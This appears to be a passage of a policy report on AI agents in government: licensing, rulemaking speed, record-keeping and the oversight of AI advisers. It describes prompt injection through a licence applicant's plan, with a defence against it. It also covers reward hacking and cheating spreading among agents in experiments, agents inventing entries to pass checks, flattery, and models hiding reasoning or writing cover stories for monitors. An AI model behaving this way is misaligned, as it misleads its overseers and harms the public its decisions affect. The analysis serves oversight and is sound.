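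Ilves and colleagues would also have legislators set broad goals and let agents adjust specific thresholds in the rules as conditions change. A city might tell its agent to bring particulate pollution below levels harmful to health at the lowest total cost, and the agent would negotiate with companies' agents to do this. The white paper's four proposed safeguards are logs of each agent's reasoning, a way for people to contest or override high-risk decisions, a legal link between each agent and a responsible person or institution, and published figures on errors and fairness. The paper doesn't cover AI safety in depth, and Ilves and colleagues acknowledge that even the most digitally advanced administrations are only starting to experiment.

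The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, wants a similar overhaul but gives staff a larger role. Large and Wain (2026), in *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, point out that spending on staff and other inputs to UK public services rose by almost 25% between 2019 and 2024, while output rose by only 14%. More than 826,000 people are waiting for a decision on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, up from about 317,000 in April 2019. Large and Wain propose a digital identity for every citizen, shared platforms for services such as health, and live data on how each service is doing. Ministers would use the data to set thresholds and step in early, which Large and Wain call "signal and steer". AI would add capacity without adding staff, but front-line professionals would get more discretion.

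### The Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates has announced a more ambitious programme of this kind than any other government has. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, promised to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying that AI can now run a series of actions "without human intervention". A taskforce under the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, is in charge of the plan. The government will also judge ministers and agency heads partly on how quickly they adopt AI.

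Early progress was modest. In mid-May the team was still identifying what it would need, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. Later that month the government launched its first four agents at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials, where Ilves also spoke. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes agents for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Most of them help staff; the customer service agent, for example, finds information for the employee who answers the public. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop to launch the project's strategic track, according to webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026).

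On 25 November the cabinet approved a national strategy and a shared platform called FedAI (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). FedAI is supposed to give every federal body secure access to AI models and let agencies reuse one another's tools. The table compares the strategy's targets, as listed in *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), with what the government had announced by the end of November.

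| Target | Progress announced |
|---|---|
| Move 50% of sectors, services and processes to agents by about April 2028 | Four agents launched, but no figure for the share moved |
| Train 80,000 federal employees | Nine companies signed up to help with training |
| Cut the time for operations and for writing strategies by at least 50% | No measurements |
| Improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90% | No measurements |
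| Run at least 90% of agent systems on secure government infrastructure | FedAI approved, with 17 partners |

The training partners include Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and local companies (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). The government also plans to open Mira, an assistant to help the public use government services, in March 2027.

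Some of the targets will be hard to check. Work that is already right 80% of the time can't become 90% more accurate. If the target means 90% fewer errors, the error rate would have to fall from 20% to 2%, and the government would need to know the current rate to measure progress. The 50% target is also ambiguous. An agency with ten processes could reach 50% by moving the five smallest to agents, even if those five handled only 5% of its cases. Ministers whose performance reviews depend on speed have a reason to count this way, or to call ordinary software an agent.

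The usage figures from the retreat came from ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. Its chief executive said that it had over 115 agents in departments such as finance and personnel, and that use of agents had reached 80% over the previous 90 days. These figures suggest that staff find the agents worth using, but they don't show whether agents would make fair decisions about the public in a ministry. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), published the day after the UAE's first announcement, warns that governments without good evidence on where agents help could invest in the wrong places and launch pilots that never grow.

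### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included an AI system called Diella, though its job was much smaller than staffing an agency. Rama said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it answered questions and helped people get official documents with an electronic stamp. That work is useful, but very different from choosing who wins a contract. Diella also wasn't legally a minister in the ordinary sense. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, so a human politician is accountable for what it does.

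When Rama announced the appointment, the government didn't explain how people would oversee Diella's work on tenders. Bidders can still bribe the people who write the criteria, enter the bids or maintain the software, even if they can't bribe the program itself. In December 2025 a court put the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged bid-rigging.

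### One licence, step by step

Suppose a café asks its local council for a licence to put tables on the pavement. In this simplified example, the café needs insurance and must leave a path two metres wide. Neighbours have 14 days to comment, and the tables must not cause "serious nuisance". An agent could handle most of the case:

| Step | What the agent does | What it can access | What the log keeps | Who answers for it |
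|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads the form, plan and insurance certificate and asks for anything missing | This application | Every document and message | Licensing team |
| Checks | Looks up the café in the business register and measures the path on the plan | Registers, without the power to change them | Each search, its result and the rule applied | Licensing team |
| Comments | Writes to neighbours and sorts their replies | Addresses on that street | Every reply in full | Licensing team |
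| Clear approval | Grants the licence if the café meets the measurable rules and nobody objects | One new entry in the licence register | Reasons, and the versions of the model and the rules | Manager who authorised the agent |
| Objection or likely refusal | Drafts a summary and options | Nothing more | The draft and the official's changes | Official who signs the decision |

The access limits matter because the agent reads documents from strangers. A dishonest applicant could try prompt injection by hiding instructions in the plan to approve it. The council could therefore use one program to read the documents and another to update the register, with the first sending the second only a few fixed items, such as the width of the path. Hidden text might still make the first program report a false width, but it couldn't make the second one issue 50 licences.

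The savings could be large. If the council gets 2,000 applications a year and officials spend 40 minutes on each, the work takes about 1,330 hours. If the agent grants 1,400 clear cases, officials spend 400 hours on the other 600 and about 23 hours checking a random 70 of the agent's approvals, at 20 minutes each. The 14-day comment period stays the same, so the café's wait shrinks by less than the workload.

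Such a sample finds common mistakes more easily than rare ones. If the agent wrongly grants one licence in 100, there will be 14 bad licences a year, and a random check of 70 has only about an even chance of finding any of them. The council would do better to add cases to the sample where mistakes are likely, such as plans with a path only just over two metres wide.

In the clear cases, the manager signs one authorisation in advance and never sees most of the licences. Ilves and colleagues raise the idea of a power of attorney for agents but leave open when an agent's output counts as an official act. In Britain, the Carltona principle doesn't clearly settle that question. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars disagree over whether responsibility should fall on the official who relied on an AI system, the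 agency that deployed it or the company that built it. For the café and its neighbours, holding the agency responsible is the most useful option, because the agency chose to use the agent, can reverse the decision and already has an appeals process. The agency can then pursue the company.

Agencies may not be set up to monitor an agent once it is running. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six officials from six German agencies. At these agencies, data protection and security teams approved a project when it started or changed, then mostly left it alone. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI specifically. Some project teams cut back their plans before submitting them for approval.

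This suits software that does the same thing every day, but an agent can act differently in each case. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the department using an agent has to supervise it continuously, with some central oversight in case the department's staff become too influenced by the agent. The study's six participants were recruited through a course that one of the researchers ran, and they can't represent every government. But they described staff outside the digital units as overworked and likely to see supervision as another burden, which suggests that continuous supervision would be difficult in practice.

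### Borrowing from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies with more expertise than they have. These agencies may drift from their purpose because of internal pressures or capture (control by an interest they should be independent of). In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025), of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that the law on such agencies offers a model for delegating to AI. Caputo focuses mainly on decisions about how to govern AI and calls the analysis preliminary, but the reasoning also applies to licences.

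AI agents would work under a limited mandate, as US government agencies do. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Since 2024, American courts have stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of the laws that empower them. By analogy, an AI agent shouldn't decide how far its own authority extends. Caputo would let an AI system do the research and propose a threshold for when a company must run full safety tests on a model, while an accountable person might still decide whether to accept the threshold. People should keep closer control over the most critical risk thresholds and over autonomous weapons.

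Oversight then relies heavily on procedure. A judge may know little about air pollution but can check whether an agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons at the time, instead of inventing better ones later. The public also takes part through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and answers them before the rule is final. This gives people who know local conditions a chance to correct the experts and makes the rule more legitimate.

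The comparison works for mandates but is weaker in other respects. One reason is that agents are copies. If a council has 50 licensing officials and one misreads a rule, about 2% of cases go wrong. If 50 copies of an agent misread it, every case goes wrong, perhaps within a day. Copies can also work together, and agents can learn to cheat from one another. But copying also lets the council rerun an application with only the applicant's name changed to see whether the decision changes, which it can't do with an official who remembers the case.

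AI agents can't be punished. Congress can cut an agency's budget, a minister can dismiss its head, and officials care about their careers, but an AI agent has no salary to lose, and switching it off may not deter the next version. Penalties can only influence the people and companies behind it, so the link between an agent and a responsible person matters much more than it does in an ordinary agency. That link won't do much good if the responsible manager has no power over the company that supplies the model.

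The duty to give reasons is the hardest to transfer to AI agents, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Rystrøm and colleagues question the value of a right to an explanation when the explanation only approximates the decision after the fact. Human officials make up justifications too. Caputo is hopeful that researchers will learn to look inside models and monitor their written reasoning, which could reveal more about an AI system than courts ever learn about a human agency, but the methods for doing this are still imperfect.

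Until AI agents improve, an agency could limit them to decisions where the stated reason is enough by itself. If the path on a café's plan is too narrow at 1.7 metres, the council should refuse the licence however the model reached its decision, and anyone with a ruler can check the width. If the agent says that the tables would cause serious nuisance, that reason is harder to check, and the real one might be something the law doesn't allow.

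Public participation also conflicts with rules that agents keep adjusting. If an agent changes a pollution threshold every week, there is no time to publish a draft and answer comments. Ilves and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from appeals, delays and even signs of emotion in people's online dealings with government. Those signals would help an agency notice problems, but they would not give people a say in a new rule before it takes effect. Legislators could keep participation meaningful by holding a full consultation on the range within which an agent may move the threshold, and another whenever the agent needs to go outside that range.

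### What agencies have to keep

A court can use an agency's reasons only if the agency keeps them. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains how existing law applies to AI. Using an AI system doesn't by itself create an official record. That depends on what the agency does with the material, such as whether officials rely on it for a decision or share it with colleagues. If an employee asks a chatbot for background and never uses the answer, the exchange is probably not a record. An employee's AI log becomes a record if a security team saves it and uses it in an investigation.

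The National Archives guidance lists five common uses of AI: research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting notes and revisions. In each, a person asks for something and decides what to do with the result. None involves an agent that handles a case by itself. The agency expects to add guidance as new uses appear.

For an American version of the café's licence, the decision and the evidence behind it would almost certainly be records. The status of the agent's working notes is less certain. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency might put the agent's notes in this category and keep only the finished decision. The café could then read the agent's explanation but would have nothing to check it against. Destroying the notes would be hard to defend, because an agency's record policies must also protect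 the rights of people affected by its actions and allow Congress to scrutinise it, but the agency might not find that out until somebody sued.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI. A simple remedy would be to keep an agent's full log until the deadline for appeals has passed. The agency should also keep the ability to run the same version of the model, since the supplier may have replaced it by the time a judge asks for the test with the name changed.

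### Who has time to check?

All these safeguards need people, and some agencies say they no longer have enough. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts. Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). But Rojas would give agents as few privileges as possible and let them run without a person in the loop only where an agency has a strong risk framework, a well-protected network and continuous monitoring.

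Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed. Phogat favours human review and considers AI already a real threat to security. Phogat compared an agency that deploys AI to someone who gives a child a gun and remains responsible for what happens.

Both were talking mainly about computer security, where Rojas's conditions make sense. Tight access limits stop an agent from deleting a database, but not from refusing a farmer a loan for a bad reason, because refusing loans would be within its permitted role. Phogat is right that responsibility stays with the agency, but that alone doesn't show that a person should approve every action. An official who approved licences as quickly as the Scottish officials checked Consult's sorting would spend 23 seconds on each, which leaves little time to check the decision.

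Agencies would do better to spend scarce staff time where a mistake would do the most harm or be hardest to undo. The council could let an agent send reminders without approval, have staff check a sample of the grants it makes, and have an official decide every refusal. An agency with too few staff to do this has a reason to delay using agents for such decisions. If it goes ahead anyway, it will also lose the experienced caseworkers who could have told it when the agent was wrong.

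Ilves and colleagues ask whether agencies should have to justify requiring human review, and whether the right to deal with a person should come with a longer wait or a fee. A wait or a fee would discourage needless requests, but the people most likely to need a human are those whose cases the agent got wrong, and many of them will have little money or time. An agency could refund the fee to anyone who wins, but it would still need enough officials to hear the appeals.

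## Is analysis what makes governments slow?

Proposals to give officials AI advisers, forecasts or simulations assume that governments would act sooner if their analysis were faster. Evidence from the United States supports this for offices with long queues of similar cases. Faster analysis would help less with a contested regulation, because officials probably spend much of the time on approvals, consultation and waiting.

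### The arithmetic of a two-year rule

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rule takes 24 months. Officials spend 12 of them on analysis, drafting and reading comments, and 12 on everything else, so f is 0.5. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times faster and the rule takes 13.2 months. If AI did that half instantly, the rule would still take 12 months. The first tenfold improvement therefore saves 10.8 months, and all later improvements together can save only another 1.2.

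If analysis took up 90% of the time, the same tenfold speed-up would cut the 24 months to about 4.6. Much of the disagreement about AI in government is about the size of f, the share of time that analysis takes up.

The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the amount of work stays the same. An office can do better than the formula predicts if it overlaps its steps, but it will do worse if it receives more material because outsiders also have AI.

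### Where the time goes

Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, cites a Government Accountability Office finding that a rule takes four years on average to go through notice and comment. Laws and White House policy set part of that time. The table lists the waiting periods, including the normal limit for White House review and the shorter limits for repeals, which date from October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Punching In*).

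| Step | Normal length | Shortcut for repeals |
|---|---|---|
| White House reviews the draft | Up to 90 days | 28 days, or 14 if the old rule is plainly unlawful |
| Public comments on the draft | Usually 30 to 60 days | None if the agency has "good cause" |
| White House reviews the final text | Up to 90 days | 28 or 14 days |
| Rule waits to take effect | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | Often none if the rule lifts a restriction |

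The periods add up to at most 300 days, or about a fifth of the four years. The other three years or so include analysis, but also negotiations with other departments, changes of leadership and drafts waiting to be read. The average doesn't show how much time each takes.

On 16 May 2025, the Department of Transportation proposed a rule about how it makes rules. It received 18 comments before the 16 June deadline (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). These can't have taken long to read, but the final version, *Administrative Rulemaking Guidance and Enforcement Procedures* (Federal Register, 2026), came out ten months after the deadline, on 27 April 2026. White House review and the autumn 2025 government shutdown may explain part of the gap.

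Other rules attract far more comments. A 2020 rulemaking on environmental reviews drew over 1.1 million, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 37,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 people. Many comments on such rules are copies, which simple software can group, but agencies still have to find the few that raise a new point.

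Environmental reviews of large projects are slow too. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. As with rules, this average covers the whole process and doesn't separate time spent on studies from time spent waiting. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023.

### A draft in 20 minutes

In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. ProPublica reported the following month that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80–90% of the work of writing a rule. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, thought a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and wanted rules to go from idea to White House review in 30 days. In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but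 one employee recalled that it lacked the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

Even if the department met its 30-day target for the draft and prepared the final version in another 30 days, the rule would take 360 days with the waiting periods at their limits. That is much less than four years, so the plan could save a lot of time if drafting and internal review are the main reasons the department has been slow. But the saving would come from finishing each version in 30 days, and a 20-minute draft leaves nearly all the checking to do.

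Zerzan also told staff that the department didn't need "a very good rule", only one that was good enough. A weak rule can cause delays later, because a court can strike it down if the agency hasn't explained its reasoning. Suppose a hasty rule takes 12 months and has a one-in-four chance of failing in court, while a careful one takes 14 months and has a one-in-twenty chance. If the agency starts again after each failure, the hasty rule takes 16 months on average and the careful one less than 15, even before counting time spent in lawsuits.

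By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it hadn't yet published. Two technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) wanted to use AI to repeal federal rules. According to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, a July 2025 presentation described software that would review about 200,000 rules and mark about 100,000 as candidates for repeal. The same presentation, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about DOGE and AI* (2025), credits the tool with "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at the housing department in under two weeks. That is more than 100 per working day.

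After an agency chooses a rule to repeal, it must normally repeal it by the same procedure it used to make it, and must consider alternatives such as repealing only part of it (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*). The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025), a list of the administration's orders and memos on regulation from that year, calls the results of DOGE's AI effort "far from clear". By October 2025, agencies were missing the deadlines in the administration's regulatory plan and courts were repeatedly blocking the administration's proposals, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda*.

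The White House responded by speeding up its own reviews and urging agencies to skip notice and comment when repealing rules they considered unlawful. The law allows this for "good cause", which courts have mostly treated as an exception for emergencies. Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had used the White House's theory.

Agencies have made more use of interim final rules, which take effect at once, with public comment afterwards. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued one that gave oil and gas companies more time to meet limits on methane. Environmental groups sued, but the court declared the case moot after the EPA replaced the interim rule with a final one in December. A challenge to a similar rule on steel plants ended the same way in July 2026. The companies got their extra time before any judge considered whether it was lawful to issue the rules without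 taking comments first.

Other shortcuts failed in court. A federal court threw out much of a February 2026 rule that changed immigration appeals, and the government has appealed. In August the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled against a rule on cooking appliances that the Biden administration had issued without advance notice. None of these cases concerned AI. The agencies saved time by moving or skipping a step, which required no new technology.

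### Offices short of analysts

Amdahl's law can understate how much AI would speed up an office with a backlog. Suppose a permit office receives 100 applications a month, decides 100 and has 600 waiting. Each file needs two days of work, but a new applicant waits six months before anyone starts on it. Someone who counted only the two days as analysis would put f at about 1% and expect almost no gain from AI. But if AI lets the staff decide 200 applications a month, they clear the backlog in six months, and later applicants wait only a short time.

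Permits are therefore a promising use. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that campaigns for lighter regulation, says a mistake on a form can send an application to the back of the queue. The US Energy Department is testing AI4IX, an assistant that finds missing paperwork in applications to connect to the electricity grid. Cato reports that a similar system in Honolulu cut the time to complete home permits by 70%. Permits for houses are much simpler than permits for power lines, so the figure may not carry over.

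Staff shortages make the case for AI stronger. The Federation of American Scientists reports cuts of 20–30% in 2025 and 2026 to roles that help other permitting staff keep up with changes in the law, and concludes that the government hadn't planned those cuts around new technology. AI could do some of that work by tracking court decisions and updating checklists. The Department of Transportation lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, in the year after President Trump returned to office. If Gemini triples the number of draft rules and the remaining lawyers review them at the same speed, the backlog will move from drafting to legal review, so AI would have to speed up both.

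Analysis can also take up more of the process than a timetable shows. In the 24-month example, suppose that six of the 12 months outside analysis are spent negotiating with another department, which keeps objecting while analysts rework the proposal. Counting those six months as analysis raises f to 0.75, and a tenfold speed-up in analysis would cut the total to 7.8 months. With faster analysis, officials could study every likely version in advance instead of one at a time. They could also calculate the effects of 50 thresholds and perhaps find one that both departments accept. This helps when departments disagree about costs or details, but it does little when they want different things.

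*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), published by Harvard, also argues that current language models can help with rulemaking and that agencies need principles for using them. This claim is more modest than the Transportation Department's and easier to defend. A model can save weeks by finding relevant studies or spotting a missing argument, even if it doesn't write the rule.

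### Approvals and old procedures

Pahlka blames slowness on what she calls a "cascade of rigidity". Lawmakers write a flexible rule, and each layer of government below them interprets it more strictly. For example, the federal law on information security offers about 300 measures, from which a software team is meant to choose the relevant ones. In practice, teams routinely have to carry out all 300, which can add months or years to a project.

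Even a simple website needs approval from several levels of managers, most of whom can't judge which measures matter. A manager who agrees to drop some measures takes the blame if something goes wrong, so it's safer to ask for all of them. Suppose a project needs ten approvals and has a 95% chance of getting each one. The chance of getting all ten is about 60%. Halving the number of approvals raises that to about 77%, but writing the proposal ten times faster doesn't change it.

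AI could fill in the paperwork for all 300 measures in an afternoon. That would help the team, but officials would then feel less pressure to drop the measures that serve no purpose. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that the Eisenhower administration regularly reviewed and streamlined its processes, which it called "work simplification", but that later governments let procedures pile up. A language model could help revive the practice by finding forms that collect the same information, though officials would still have to agree to abolish one of them.

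Pahlka thinks governments need both AI and reform to rebuild state capacity. She wants agencies to trust staff to use their judgement and to hire more people who can build things. Her evidence is mostly telling cases, which show how approvals cause delay but can't show how much of the average delay they cause. Financial supervision offers another such case, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had found serious problems well before it failed.

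Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues argue in *Governing with AI*, a University of Ottawa policy brief, that AI is no shortcut to reform, because a government that uses it to speed up old processes will automate their faults. They recommend that officials redesign a service around a specific problem before automating it, starting with small projects and dropping those that fail. This makes sense when a process is badly designed, but if a sound process has a backlog, waiting for a redesign keeps applicants in the queue for no reason. Régis and colleagues themselves warn against waiting until every risk is gone.

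Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, and they reject the idea that superintelligence will simply remove such bottlenecks. They want serious reforms but also value institutions as a source of stability, which implies that some slow steps are worth keeping. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to gather evidence on these bottlenecks.

The main objection to their view is that AI might also take over the approvals and negotiations. Justin Ubert, who works on cybersecurity at the Federal Transit Administration, told a conference in January 2026 that many people see humans as a "choke point", and predicted that officials would eventually just monitor dealings between AI systems. In the formula, f would then approach 1. It can't reach 1 while the law requires time for the public to read a proposal, and an approval that takes a second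 may no longer protect anyone. Whether f gets close to 1 therefore depends on both what AI can do and which checks people are willing to give up.

### When everyone else has AI

AI also makes it easier to write to governments. In 2017 bots sent the Federal Communications Commission more than a million comments, in the names of invented people, asking it to repeal its net neutrality rules. The Brennan Center says regulators detected this only because hundreds of thousands of the comments were so alike. A language model can word every comment differently, which would make a similar campaign harder to detect.

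Agencies are responding with AI of their own. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that judges whether each comment supports or opposes a rule. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. But according to Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, agencies generally want substantive and technical information from comments, and the law mostly doesn't let them count opinions. Counting supporters and opponents quickly therefore does little to help agencies meet their legal obligations. Former officials also warn that courts may overturn rules if an agency can't explain how its AI reached its conclusions.

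A few thousand good objections may give an agency more work than a million fake opinions, because agencies have to respond to significant comments, and a comment that identifies a real flaw is significant whoever or whatever wrote it. In the 24-month example, suppose AI makes the agency's analysts ten times faster, but outsiders use AI to send five times as much material that needs analysis. The 12 months of analysis then shrink to six, and the rule takes 18 months instead of the 13.2 it would take without the extra material. If the material grows tenfold, the rule takes 24 months again.

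The same could happen with permit applications, appeals and lawsuits. Some of the extra filings would benefit the public, since people who could never afford a lawyer or consultant could make their case properly. Officials and judges would still have to handle them. An agency can use AI to sort applications, but judges have to hear and decide cases themselves, so cheap lawsuits could slow down the step governments can speed up least.

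### Acting before consulting

Governments can move much faster in an emergency. The US government didn't wait for a public consultation before issuing the order that led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models within hours. American law also provides for urgent cases. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a 1947 Justice Department manual that gives an air accident as an example. If investigators learn that a safety rule needs changing, the regulator can change it immediately.

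In emergencies, governments speed up mainly by postponing consultation and cutting approvals, which shows that procedure often determines how fast they move. But they also act on less evidence, so AI could be more useful for improving urgent decisions than for speeding them up. For example, officials with six hours to decide whether to restrict a product could use AI to assess several options in that time instead of one.

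Governments can also settle some arguments before an emergency starts. Enow suggests, among other reforms, standing expert bodies that can make quick technical decisions within limits set by elected representatives, subject to later review. Legislators would still need time to agree on the limits, but they would do it once rather than during each crisis.

Postponed consultation is easy to forget. A study cited by Hart-Curran and Kranz found that agencies never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules they had published since the early 1990s. AI could help officials sort the comments on those rules and draft corrections faster, and the rules would already protect the public while they did so.

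## What if the AI advisers are misaligned, biased or captured?

Faster analysis helps a government only if officials can rely on it. Suppose a benefits ministry asks an AI adviser whether to renew its contract for software that sorts disability claims. The adviser recommends renewal, and this turns out to be a bad decision. The cause may be an ordinary mistake, but four other explanations are more worrying. The adviser may be misaligned and have learned to write briefings that pass the ministry's checks whether or not the advice is sound. It may be biased towards the answer the minister seems to want, or in a way nobody has noticed. Its supplier or an official may have steered it. Or its advice may have been poor for years, and the staff who would have noticed have left.

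A minister would read much the same briefing whether the AI adviser was misaligned, biased or captured, but the remedies differ. Consulting a second model from another company might reveal that the first supplier had steered its model's advice, but it wouldn't help much if both models tend to agree with the minister.

### Cheating that spreads

An AI system can be misaligned without plotting anything. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and a model can learn to pass a check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. A ministry could create the same problem if its software rejects any briefing without a cost estimate, because an agent that can't find an estimate may make one up.

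Agents that work in teams also read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the software had accepted or rejected each program. These are some results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most:

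| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team file and a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and nearly always rejected | 34% |

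Agents seem to treat the word "accepted" as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. But other agents can also learn a working method from the cheat, which is probably why a third of them cheated even after a reviewer had rejected it. Warnings helped most when they came early. In teams whose file didn't mark anything as accepted or rejected, a chat message from an honest agent cut the number who cheated from 54 in 84 to 18. Once the software had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

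Vaid also planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Cheating did persist within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

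These findings come from programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a ministry can't solve the problem by choosing a trustworthy company once.

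The lesson for a ministry is mostly about how it checks the agents' work. A permit agent that can't find a flood survey might mark the survey as "not needed". If the software only checks that the box contains something, it accepts the file, and 50 other agents that share the case notes can now see a shortcut that works. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. The ministry could do this by having an official re-examine a few files for things the agents don't know anyone is checking.

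Testing a model before buying it is hard because models can misjudge whether a situation is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models from several companies often gave invalid reasons for treating the people they were attacking as simulated.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, because the models are hard to control in internal tests. Some of these models hide their reasoning or write a harmless cover story for the people monitoring them. Other insiders think the problems are fixable, and some of the sources may be trying to win an argument at work. OpenAI told Mills that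 it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

A ministry that buys a released model gets a less capable system than the ones these employees fear. But a government that wants to keep pace will go on buying newer models, and the reported problems get worse as models improve. If the companies respond by withholding their best models, officials will have less capable advisers than the firms they regulate have.

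### Flattery and hidden slants

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to agree.

Ministers already have trouble getting frank advice, and an AI adviser that flatters would make this worse because it is always available and sounds impartial. The wording of a question may be enough to cause the problem, since "What is the case for renewing this contract?" invites a different answer from "Should we renew it?" A private office could guard against this by having a civil servant ask the model two versions of each important question, one leaning each way, without saying which answer the minister prefers. If the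 model supports whichever side the question leans towards, its support is not evidence for either.

A slant can be harder to notice than flattery because it doesn't change with the user. It may come from the training data or from the choices of the people who trained the model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant set to favour one side, and both their texts and their views in a later survey leaned towards that side. Officials also use AI assistants to draft briefings, so a slanted one could influence both the briefing and the official's own views. Some governments have responded by requiring AI models to be politically neutral, but many slants that matter to a ministry aren't political. For example, an adviser might favour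 well-known suppliers, or solutions that people have written about in English.

### What officials do with the advice

Advice does less harm if officials catch its mistakes. Much of the concern about automation bias goes back to laboratory studies such as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Those students responded to 59% of the problems the aid failed to flag, while students without an aid responded to 97% of them.

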